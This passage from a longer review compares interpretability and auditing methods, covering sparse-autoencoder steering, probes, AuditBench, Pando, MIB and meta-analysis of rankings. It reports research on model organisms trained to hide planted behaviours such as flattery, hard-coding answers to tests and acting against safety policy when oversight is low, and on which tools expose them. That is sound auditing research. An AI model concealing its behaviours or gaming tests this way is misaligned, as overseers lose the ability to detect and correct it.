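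The paper's subtitle was "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Prompting, fine-tuning and DiffMean did outperform them, but autoencoders beat several other supervised methods, including linear probes, which scored 0.098 on steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions of the entries partly explained the autoencoders' results. When they used the training examples to choose the best entry for detecting each concept, autoencoders' AUROC on a separate detection task rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

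Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation. Some entries respond to a concept in the input, others push the model to write about it, and few do both. For instance, amplifying an entry that responds to the word "primary" eventually made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". They proposed an output score, which measures how much amplifying an entry raises the probability of the words associated with it, and discarded entries with low scores. Their results for the larger Gemma model stand here beside those of Wu and colleagues:

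| Version | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, activation held at a fixed value (Wu and colleagues) | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| Autoencoder, main version (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, strictest filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| DiffMean (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
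| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement appeared when Arad and colleagues reran the original experiment, before any filtering. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge might be responsible. The mean score rose by 0.247, from 0.140 to 0.387, which is too much to plausibly come from chance in the sampling. Scores between 0 and 2 with those means can't have standard deviations above about 0.51 and 0.79, so with 500 concepts the standard error of the difference is at most 0.042. Something systematic must have changed, perhaps the judge's behaviour or a detail of the steering code.

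The filtered scores are also hard to compare with the rivals' scores, because they average only the entries that passed the filter, while the rivals' scores cover all 500 concepts. If the concepts that the filter kept are easier, the rivals would do better on them too. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared filters more fairly on the smaller Gemma model. It applied them to the same generated texts and marks, and tracked the average score as each filter kept more or fewer concepts. On this measure, a new filter based on an AI agent's description of what activates an entry and how it affects the output beat the output-score filter by 30.5 per cent and no filter by 23.2 per cent. These figures imply that the output-score filter was slightly worse than no filter in that setting.

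### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found and labelled the entries differently in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for entries whose activity predicted a tag. After discarding rare tags and entries with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, autoencoders now came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, though its lead nearly disappeared on the score for including the concept. Steering, which Jørgensen and Hansen describe as "controlled damage", still did more harm to the rest of the response than prompting did.

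| | AxBench | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 per layer, sampled from a list of entry descriptions | Common forum tags that matched an entry well |
| Choice of entry | The one whose automatic description is the concept | The one that best predicts the tag, if its output score is high enough |
| Intervention | Adds the entry's direction | Holds the entry's activation at a fixed value |
| Steering strength | 14 options, chosen on 5 instructions and scored on 5 others | 20 options, cross-validated on 20 instructions |
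| Layers of the larger model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

The two papers disagree about one of these differences, how AxBench chose steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all entries, whereas they chose one for each entry in their rebuttal. But Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they chose the strength independently for every concept. If so, both papers tuned it for each entry, and the rebuttal differed mainly in having more data for each choice.

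The choice of entries probably mattered more. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave both groups their original automatic descriptions, the entries they had selected still steered better than random ones. This held even without the output-score filter, which made only a modest difference. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums and found broadly similar results on the other layer and forums, so overfitting is not an obvious explanation either.

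The concepts changed along with the method, however, which weakens the claim that autoencoders nearly match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on the new tags with the same instructions, so the comparison between autoencoders and prompting is paired. Prompting scored higher than it had in AxBench, possibly because the tags are simpler than the old descriptions. LoRA might have improved on the tags as well, but they used its published score, which came from the old descriptions.

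The judge also made errors. An entry for "cavalry" turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and the judge gave the response 0 on whether it included the concept. The other two marks were 1, so changing that mark to 1 would have raised the response's score from 0 to 1. Such errors affect a ranking only if they are more common for some methods than for others. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence of this, although the students tended to give some higher marks than the judge did.

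The two results are compatible because they measure different things. AxBench measures how well a method can steer towards a concept chosen by someone else, using the descriptions available at the time. The rebuttal measures how well an autoencoder can steer towards the concepts it represents best. The first matters more to a user who needs one particular concept, and the second to a researcher who wants to know whether autoencoders find directions that influence the model. Jørgensen and Hansen have shown that the low scores in AxBench were not a fixed property of autoencoders, at least on Gemma, but they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach.

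Better selection of entries may raise the scores further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the entries with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering.

### A stronger baseline can reverse the verdict

Although better tuning helped autoencoders in the steering dispute, they compared less well in a study of probes once the baselines were improved. That study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested whether probes work better on autoencoder entries than on ordinary activations. It used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had made the front page.

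The test simulates a practitioner's choice of tools. For each task, the practitioner tries five standard kinds of classifier, picks the best on validation data and records its AUROC on separate test data. The practitioner then repeats this with autoencoder probes added to the options. If these probes offer something new, the final score should rise. Picking the best option on the test data would unfairly favour autoencoders, because there are many of them to try and one would probably do well by luck.

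With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding the probes brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

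These results conflicted with an earlier report from Anthropic researchers, who had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues traced a possible reason. The earlier probes used each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text, while their own used only the final token (a token is a word or part of a word). They tried both versions, then gave the baseline a way to use the whole text too:

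| Autoencoder probe | Baseline | Share of tasks the autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | Final token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Final token | 19.6% |
| Best of both | Best of both | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent wins disappeared once the baseline had the same information and learned which tokens to attend to. The earlier study's baseline could also use the whole text, but it did so by taking the maximum of each raw activation, which works poorly.

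A baseline also matched a less formal autoencoder result. One autoencoder entry seemed to reveal many wrong labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which looked like a distinctive benefit of interpretable entries. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that logistic regression could identify the errors too. They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

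They conclude that researchers should put equal effort into optimising the baselines. This is hard to enforce, because effort has no agreed unit and the inventors of a new method know it better than they know its rivals. Giving each method the same number of hyperparameter trials is a reasonable start, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the decisive improvement came from redesigning the baseline.

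### Ranking methods or ranking implementations?

A benchmark tests a particular implementation of a method. For sparse autoencoders, that includes the dictionary, the rule for choosing entries, the way of intervening, the steering strength and the amount of tuning. The score depends on all of these choices, so a claim about the method itself needs further evidence that other competent implementations would score similarly.

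On AxBench, the four autoencoder versions at layer 20 range from 0.126 to 0.546, a spread of 0.42, while DiffMean led the main version by only 0.13. The published ranking of those two methods could easily reverse with a different implementation, and checking this would require rerunning DiffMean with equal care. Prompting's lead over the autoencoders is more secure. It scored above 1.07 at both layers, almost twice the best autoencoder result, and stayed ahead after several serious attempts to improve the autoencoders, including in the rebuttal.

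An auditor who has to pick a tool today may find a ranking of implementations more useful than a ranking of methods. If good steering requires a selection procedure that the auditor doesn't have, the relevant score is the lower one, obtained without that procedure. A laboratory deciding whether to continue research on a method learns more from the method's best result so far, provided rival methods have had the same chance to improve.

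## Does the ranking hold when the target model or task changes?

Even when a comparison is fair and precise, its result comes from particular target models. An auditor will use the winning method on a different model, perhaps one with a behaviour that arose in a way no benchmark reproduces. Several recent studies keep the methods fixed and vary the target or the task. In their results, some rankings hardly change, some leads shrink to almost nothing, and some reverse.

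### Four kinds of target in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 targets in AuditBench from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hard-coding answers to impossible programming tests. They trained each behaviour into some targets using conversations that display it (transcript-trained) and into others using 40,000 invented documents that describe it (document-trained).

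They then trained the targets not to admit the behaviour, again in two ways. In supervised concealment training, a target learns to imitate evasive replies to prompts that had previously drawn a confession. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) also uses the confessions as examples of what to avoid, and its targets confess less often. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gives 56 targets.

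A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent carries out each audit. It can chat with the target in all 13 configurations and has one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end it submits ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if a judge model finds the hidden behaviour among them. Each configuration had 16 runs on every target.

| Configuration | Success over all targets |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
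| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three leading tools are all black-box methods. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, its reply begins with words the auditor chooses. "Scaffolded" means a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results together. Without scaffolding, the three techniques did no better than plain chat.

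Scaffolded text completion had the highest overall score, 58.0 per cent, but that figure is not representative of its performance on any of the four kinds of target. It succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits on document-trained targets with supervised concealment and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO, so its average on transcript-trained targets must have been about 31 per cent. The gap probably arises because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when it writes freely, while a model trained on conversations has no such documents to reproduce.

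The five white-box tools are two kinds of steering vector, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. On the easiest targets they averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for plain chat, but this advantage did not carry over:

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | White-box average compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 6.7 points higher |
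| Transcripts | Supervised | Within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

These differences nearly cancel when averaged over all 56 targets, leaving the white-box average within half a point of plain chat. That makes the tools look useless, though they may help on one kind of target and hurt on two others.

Either deficit, taken alone, could be noise. Plain chat had only 224 runs on each kind of target, so its success rate has a standard error of up to about 3.3 points. The swing from 6.7 points ahead to 3.8 points behind is harder to explain as noise, because it is at least twice its standard error if we treat the 14 behaviours as fixed and the runs as independent.

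The white-box average also combines very different tools. On the easiest targets, steering with an honesty vector scored 11 points below plain chat, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51 per cent, 11 points above plain chat.

On transcript-trained targets with KTO, the hardest kind, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat. No tool beat it by more than 2.1 points, or about five runs in 224. For an auditor facing such a target, a high overall ranking is therefore almost no reason to choose a tool over plain chat.

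Tuning may explain part of this pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the targets, all with supervised concealment training, and the overall results include those targets. The tools might have done better on KTO-trained targets if some of the development targets had been trained that way. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because half of the development targets were transcript-trained, and white-box tools helped little on transcript-trained targets too.

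### Why useful evidence may not lead to a successful audit

The ranking also depends on who uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without an agent and checked whether its output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test failed to improve an agent's audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One problem is that agents don't use good tools enough. When text completion was available without scaffolding, the agent never tried it in about two thirds of runs. With this plain version, the agent succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on the document-trained targets whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

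Another is that a noisy tool can distract the agent from a better approach. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Something similar happened with transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

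Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. On the target that hard-codes test answers, the sparse autoencoder flagged entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were a good clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

A ranking by evidence and a ranking by successful audits can therefore differ even on the same targets. An expert who knows how to follow up an autoencoder's output might care more about the first, while a company that runs automated audits needs the second. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, so the order of the tools could change even if the tools and targets stay the same.

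### A defect in half of the targets

The targets may have unintended faults. After training the first set of targets, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In 2,240 of them, the target finished its reply and then invented a message from the user. All but five of these transcripts came from targets trained with KTO.

The cause was an error in the KTO data. In an average of 11.2 per cent of training pairs, the text the model was supposed to imitate was a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. In a test of the worst model, the share of responses flagged for an invented user message fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

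The main conclusion did not change after the correction. In Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary, which predates the correction, plain chat succeeded about 37 per cent of the time and scaffolded black-box tools were already the most effective. But the error could easily have affected some tools more than others. User sampling, for instance, has the target write user messages, and training on the faulty data had led it to do that at the wrong moment. A benchmark with only KTO targets would have had no unaffected group to reveal the problem.

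### A new winner with the same weakness

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a newer white-box method with an even more uneven record on AuditBench. The auditor subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, which leaves only the changes made in fine-tuning. The auditor then uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix of changes into components ordered by size, keeps only the largest, adds it back to the original model and asks the resulting model about its quirks. The hope is that the largest component contains the planted behaviour and the smaller ones contain the concealment training.

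The method succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of audits when the target was trained on documents, but on only 18 to 38 per cent when it was trained on transcripts, which is close to or below the rate for plain chat. It still had the highest mean of any tool in the comparison. The midpoints of these ranges are about 92 and 28 per cent, so a mean near 60 per cent would be a poor forecast for either kind of target.

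One proposed explanation is that document-trained models were trained on explicit descriptions of their behaviour and can repeat them once the concealment is gone, while transcript-trained models were trained only on examples of the behaviour. Before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59 per cent of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on transcripts also spread the weight changes over more components, which may make the behaviour harder to isolate.

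The comparison with other AuditBench tools is not quite fair to either side. The new method needs the original model, which an outside auditor may not have, and its investigator was GPT-5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. But the investigator saw replies to 15 fixed prompts and could not ask follow-up questions. These differences don't explain the contrast between the two kinds of target, because the procedure was the same for both.

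*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same contrast for this method and introduces a black-box alternative that compares the fine-tuned model's next-word scores with a reference model's and exaggerates the differences. This makes words the fine-tuned model would normally suppress appear in its output. The alternative performed as well as the white-box method and could also work without the original model.

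The method also seems to depend on the model having only one behaviour to find. In a small trial on a different model organism, which had learned to exploit 52 biases, keeping only the largest component revealed none of them, while keeping the largest three revealed three of them.

### When some targets are harder than others

AuditBench did not match its targets for how strongly they show the planted behaviour, so a target might be difficult only because it rarely shows the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this difference. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, to each have one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted training so that models with the same behaviour showed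 it about equally often, for example in roughly 30 per cent of relevant replies for cakes and 75 per cent for submarines.

They used seven training methods. Three taught the behaviour after ordinary training had finished, using transcripts, documents or DPO (training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies). Three more mixed the same material with unrelated data. The last, integrated DPO, added the behaviour to the data for the model's original DPO stage, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

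They then applied activation oracles, activation steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences in format between layers. Even when the behaviour was equally strong across models, the training method made a large difference to how much each technique revealed. Models trained with integrated DPO were usually among the hardest for oracles and steering. Otherwise, the order of difficulty was largely inconsistent across behaviours and sometimes changed with the base model. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

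The hardest targets were made by distillation, which trains a fresh model on the replies of one that already has the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in the distilled models, compared with 41.1 per cent in the directly trained ones. Changing the order of the training data had little effect. This suggests the other differences are not just due to chance in training, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake behaviour, where most scores were too low to vary much.

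The study ranks targets by how easy they are to interpret, not methods by how good they are, so it does not show that the ranking of interpretability methods is unstable. Its scores for the four techniques are also not all in the same units. Oracles are scored by their rate of correct answers, steering by a rating from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by the total probability of relevant words.

An invented example, with all scores on one scale, shows why the two kinds of ranking can come apart:

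| Case | Method | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | B | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In case 1, a different target is harder for each method, but A does better than B on both. In case 2, Y is harder for both methods, but A does better on X and B does better on Y. An inconsistent order of difficulty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a crossover, where one method is truly better in some settings and truly worse in others.

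It does have one implication for leads. In the notation used earlier for scores,

lead of A on X − lead of A on Y = [s(A, X) − s(A, Y)] − [s(B, X) − s(B, Y)]

If one target is harder for A and the other is harder for the other method, the two brackets have opposite signs, so A's lead must differ between the targets. In case 1 it falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Whether the lead also changes sign depends on its initial size. If the order of difficulty changes only between behaviours, and in the same way for every method, the leads can stay the same.

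The study shows that a score on one set of model organisms poorly predicts the score on another set with the same behaviour but different training. It also shows how a benchmark can fail to rank methods. When the students learned from DPO-trained models, activation oracles succeeded only 5.6 per cent of the time. Any other method that also does badly on such targets will score almost the same, however well it does on other targets.

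### A ranking that mostly holds

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give the best evidence that some rankings hold. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no from ten named fields. The scenarios were buying a car, choosing a film and deciding whether to violate a safety policy. Each model learned a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields, such as "yes if oversight is low and logging is off".

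A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons based on fields that the rule ignores, and a third had no training in explanation. There are 20 models for each combination of explanation training, scenario and rule size. With three scenarios and four rule sizes, that makes 720 in total.

Every method starts with the same ten examples of the target model's decisions. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule from the examples and any extra information the method supplies, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the target model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The score is the share of these decisions that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. One black-box method asks the target model for a reason by starting its reply with its decision and the word "because". Relevance patching (RelP), a gradient-based white-box method, estimates how much each field contributed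 to the decision.

| Extra information | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Prompting for a reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 77.1% |
| None (examples only) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 74.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
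| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.2% |

RelP ranks first and plain gradients second among the white-box methods in all three conditions, and both beat the examples alone. The other white-box methods change rank, but mostly by amounts that could be noise.

Prompting for a reason has the same mean score as plain gradients, but it scores 6.0 points higher when explanations are faithful and 4.5 points lower when they are misleading. An auditor who suspects a model of deception should therefore not treat the two methods as equivalent.

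Prompting and RelP also switch order depending on the target model's explanations. Prompting trails RelP by 3.3 points when the model gives no explanation, leads by 2.4 when its explanations are faithful, and trails by 5.6 when they are misleading. The reversal is uncertain because the 2.4-point lead is about 1.4 standard errors, estimated from the published confidence intervals and ignoring that both methods were tested on the same models. The gap between the methods shifts by 8 points between faithful and misleading explanations, which is about three standard errors, so RelP's advantage almost certainly depends on whether the explanations are faithful.

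Zhong and colleagues derive a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions of a model's decisions. The limit depends on I, the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the input already provide. I is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the predictor makes the best possible use of everything it has, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √(I/2), so a tool that adds 0.005 nats can raise it by at most 5 percentage points. When a model honestly states its whole rule, the tool can add almost no information.

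A white-box tool compared only with a weak black-box method may therefore get credit for information that a better prompt would have obtained. RelP's steady score across the three conditions is also partly due to the experiment's design. The agent using RelP never sees the model's explanation, so neither a true nor a false explanation could affect its score.

RelP also stays ahead of the examples alone, but the size of its lead varies. The lead is about 10 points with three examples and no faithful explanation, and 4.7 points with ten examples and no explanation. It shrinks further as more examples become available. Zhong and colleagues found consistent rankings from 3 examples to 50 and no significant qualitative differences between the three scenarios.

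The complexity of the rule matters in a less obvious way. In the models with no training in explanation, RelP's lead over the examples alone changes as follows:

| Fields in the rule | Lead in prediction accuracy | Lead in identifying the right fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 2 | 6.5 points | 14.7 points |
| 3 | 6.4 points | 23.4 points |
| 4 | 3.6 points | 22.7 points |

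Almost every method predicts well when the rule depends on one field, so the best method can't lead by much. When the rule depends on four, RelP still identifies the relevant fields much better than its rivals, but ten examples are rarely enough to work out the exact thresholds, and every method's accuracy is between 57 and 61 per cent. RelP's lead in identifying fields suggests that it remains useful on complex rules but that the predictor can't turn its output into correct answers, much as the agents in AuditBench failed to act on good evidence. Judged by accuracy alone, RelP would appear to become less useful as rules get more complex.

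A plausible reason for RelP's consistency is that it detects which inputs affect the decision, which is useful in every scenario, whereas the logit lens mostly detects what the input is about. Zhong and colleagues examined what determines the importance that each method assigns to a field. Whether the field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation for RelP and about 2 per cent for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47 per cent of the variation depended simply on which field it was.

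The ranking also held when an AI research agent tried to improve on it. Over about 25 hours and 78 experiments, the agent found a combination that beat RelP by one or two points, but it found no new source of information. It tried and discarded sparse autoencoders and attention weights, among other things.

Every target in Pando comes from the same two-billion-parameter model, every input has ten labelled fields, and every rule is a small decision tree. RelP's lead over the other white-box methods has held across changes in subject matter, explanation and the number of examples, but nobody has shown that it holds for another base model or for a behaviour that doesn't depend on inputs with labelled fields.

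### Different tasks and base models

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB partly to fill this gap, because earlier benchmarks tended to compare methods of one type or to use specific tasks and models. MIB covers four tasks and five models, and it has two leaderboards. On the circuit leaderboard, a method ranks a model's components by importance, and the score summarises how well circuits of various sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. On the concept leaderboard, a method finds the part of an activation that represents something specific, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Researchers then change that part and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

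Some broad orderings emerge. On circuits, the best methods either estimated each component's effect with gradients or learned which components to keep. On concepts, the best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn the directions in activation space that control the concept. Sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels, did no better overall than the model's neurons.

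Sparse autoencoders ranked much less consistently than that summary suggests. Mueller and colleagues describe them as "high-variance", sometimes close to the best methods and sometimes close to the worst. This makes sense because an autoencoder's dictionary is fixed before anyone chooses the task. It does well when one entry happens to match the concept and badly when the concept is split among many entries. DAS can adapt its directions to each task if labels are available.

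Later entries also changed which methods ranked highest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Combining several circuit methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. For concepts, methods that used non-linear functions improved results substantially. The original leaders were therefore the best methods available in early 2025, and even a ranking that was consistent across tasks could change as new methods appeared.

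Further evidence on base models comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They studied 11 models from five families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. One of their tools is a direction in activation space that scores how likely an answer is to be correct, which they learned from 50 labelled questions. They compared it with the model's own choice among the same answers:

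| Question set | Models on which the direction did better | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11 of 11 | +31 to +44 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 10 of 11 | −3 to +35 points |

On TruthfulQA, the methods rank in the same order for every model, and the direction's lead is fairly steady. On ARC-Challenge, its margin ranges from a 35-point lead on the largest Qwen model to a 3-point deficit on the smallest Llama model, though that deficit is small enough to be noise on 500 questions. The direction's wins are not surprising, since it uses labelled examples. But the results show that changing the base model can affect the margin a lot on one task and hardly at all on another.

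Armstrong and colleagues found that a tool built for one model can work in another. They learned a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer a direction that makes a model refuse requests. The transferred direction was as effective as one built for the new model, once the map's training data included 32 unlabelled prompts of the relevant kind. This doesn't show that the tool would keep its place in a ranking, because another tool might transfer just as well, or work better in the new model from the start.

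### Stable orders, changes of size and crossovers

The results fall into three groups when the target model or task changes. In a stable order, the same method wins by a broadly similar amount. Where only the size of the lead changes, the same method wins or ties in every setting, but its lead varies widely. In a crossover, the winner changes.

| Comparison | What changed | Lead of the first method | Pattern |
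|---|---|---|---|
| RelP and examples only (Pando) | Type of explanation | 4.7, 6.4 and 3.7 points | Stable order |
| Correctness direction and the model's own choice, TruthfulQA | Base model | 31 to 44 points | Stable order |
| RelP and examples only (Pando) | Number of examples | About 10 points with three, 4.7 with ten | Change of size only |
| Scaffolded text completion and plain chat (AuditBench) | How the target was trained | From 46.4 points to 2.1 or less | Change of size, possibly a crossover |
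| White-box average and plain chat (AuditBench) | How the target was trained | From 6.7 to −3.8 points | Probable crossover |
| Prompting for a reason and plain gradients (Pando) | Type of explanation | −1.5, 6.0 and −4.5 points | Crossover |

The boundaries are not sharp, because noise can make a steady lead look variable or push a small one below zero. Separating noise from real variation requires formal measures of variation. Whether a method's rank is stable also depends on which rival we compare it with. RelP has a stable lead over the examples alone, but not over prompting the model for a reason.

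The methods whose leads changed most rely on something the new setting removed. Prompting for a reason relies on the model giving honest reasons. Text completion and the method based on weight differences work best when the target was trained on descriptions of its own behaviour. RelP needs only that the input influences the decision in a traceable way, which is true of every Pando model. Before trusting a method that wins on average, an auditor can check what it relies on and whether the next target is likely to provide it.

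For the targets that matter most, we often don't know whether the ranking holds. If a dangerous behaviour emerged during ordinary training, there would not be 40,000 documents describing it, and the model might or might not explain itself honestly. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that nobody knows which of their own four kinds of target best resembles a future frontier model.

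## How can variation between settings be measured?

Every lead compared so far is an estimate, so it would vary a little from one target to the next even if the true advantage never changed. Medical researchers have the same problem when they pool drug trials, because each trial measures the drug's effect with some error, and the true effect may also depend on the patients, the dose or the hospital. Random-effects meta-analysis separates these two kinds of variation. To use it here, we treat each setting as a trial and method A's lead over method B as the effect.

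### The model and its formulas

Suppose there are K settings, and setting j gives an estimated lead yⱼ with standard error sⱼ. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues describe a two-level model in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026). The estimate yⱼ is the true lead in that setting plus random error of typical size sⱼ. The true leads come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation tau. If tau is zero, A has the same true lead in every setting and the estimates differ only because of noise. Mátrai and colleagues think a tau of zero is very rarely plausible in medicine or the social sciences.

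The calculation starts by giving each setting a weight of wⱼ = 1/sⱼ², so that precise estimates count for more. Cochran's Q then adds up the squared distances from the weighted mean ȳ:

Q = Σⱼ wⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)²

If only noise were at work, Q would be about K − 1 on average. A much larger value is evidence that the true leads differ. I-squared turns the excess into a share of the observed variation:

I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q

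The oldest common estimate of tau uses the same excess:

tau² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ)

Both estimates are set to zero if they are negative. When every setting has the same standard error s, the second formula reduces to the sample variance of the leads minus s².

To estimate μ, we average the leads again with weights of 1/(sⱼ² + tau²). Two 95 per cent intervals follow:

confidence interval for the mean = estimate of μ ± t(K − 1) × SE

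prediction interval = estimate of μ ± t(K − 2) × √(tau² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated mean. If the leads have equal standard errors, SE is their sample standard deviation divided by √K. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It is close to 1.96 when there are many settings and larger when there are few.

### Eight target models

In an invented example, A's lead over B on eight target models is 40, 35, 30, 20, 10, 5, 0 and −5 percentage points, each with a standard error of 5. The mean lead is 16.9. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1,997, and dividing by 5² gives a Q of 79.9. The sample variance of the leads is 285.3, so tau² is 285.3 − 5² = 260.3.

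| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could noise alone explain the differences between targets? | Q | 79.9, against about 7 from noise alone |
| How much of the observed variation is real? | I-squared | 91% |
| How much does the true lead vary? | tau | 16.1 points |
| What is the lead, if it is the same everywhere? | Confidence interval with tau fixed at zero | 13.4 to 20.3 |
| What is the average lead, if it may vary? | Confidence interval with tau estimated | 2.8 to 31.0 |
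| What is the true lead on a new target? | Prediction interval | −25 to 59 |

The first confidence interval is far too narrow because it assumes that A's true lead is the same on all eight targets, and Q shows that it isn't. Allowing the lead to vary makes the interval four times as wide, but it still lies above zero, so we can be reasonably confident that A is better on average across targets like these.

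The prediction interval extends well below zero, so A could easily lose on the next target. This doesn't contradict the confidence interval, which covers only the mean across targets. Testing more targets makes the mean more certain but doesn't reduce the variation between targets. With 80 targets showing the same spread, the confidence interval would run from 13.1 to 20.6, but the prediction interval would still run from about −15 to 49. The prediction interval can never be much narrower than 1.96 × tau on either side of the mean.

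The same thing happens with real drugs. Mátrai and colleagues reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine at a dose of 10 mg. On a 60-point depression scale, patients who took it improved by 3.57 points more than those on placebo (confidence interval 2.17 to 4.97). The widest of their prediction intervals ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.94 points worse. The drug works on average, but in some populations similar to those in the trials it might work no better than placebo.

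An interval from −25 to 59 doesn't show how likely a loss is. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* proposes reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. If we take 10 points as the smallest lead that matters, and treat the estimated mean and tau as exact, A would lead by at least 10 points on 67 per cent of new targets and trail by at least 10 on 5 per cent. On the other 29 per cent, the choice would matter little. In total, A would trail on 15 per cent of new targets, or about 18 per cent after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

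### Why I-squared does not measure the spread

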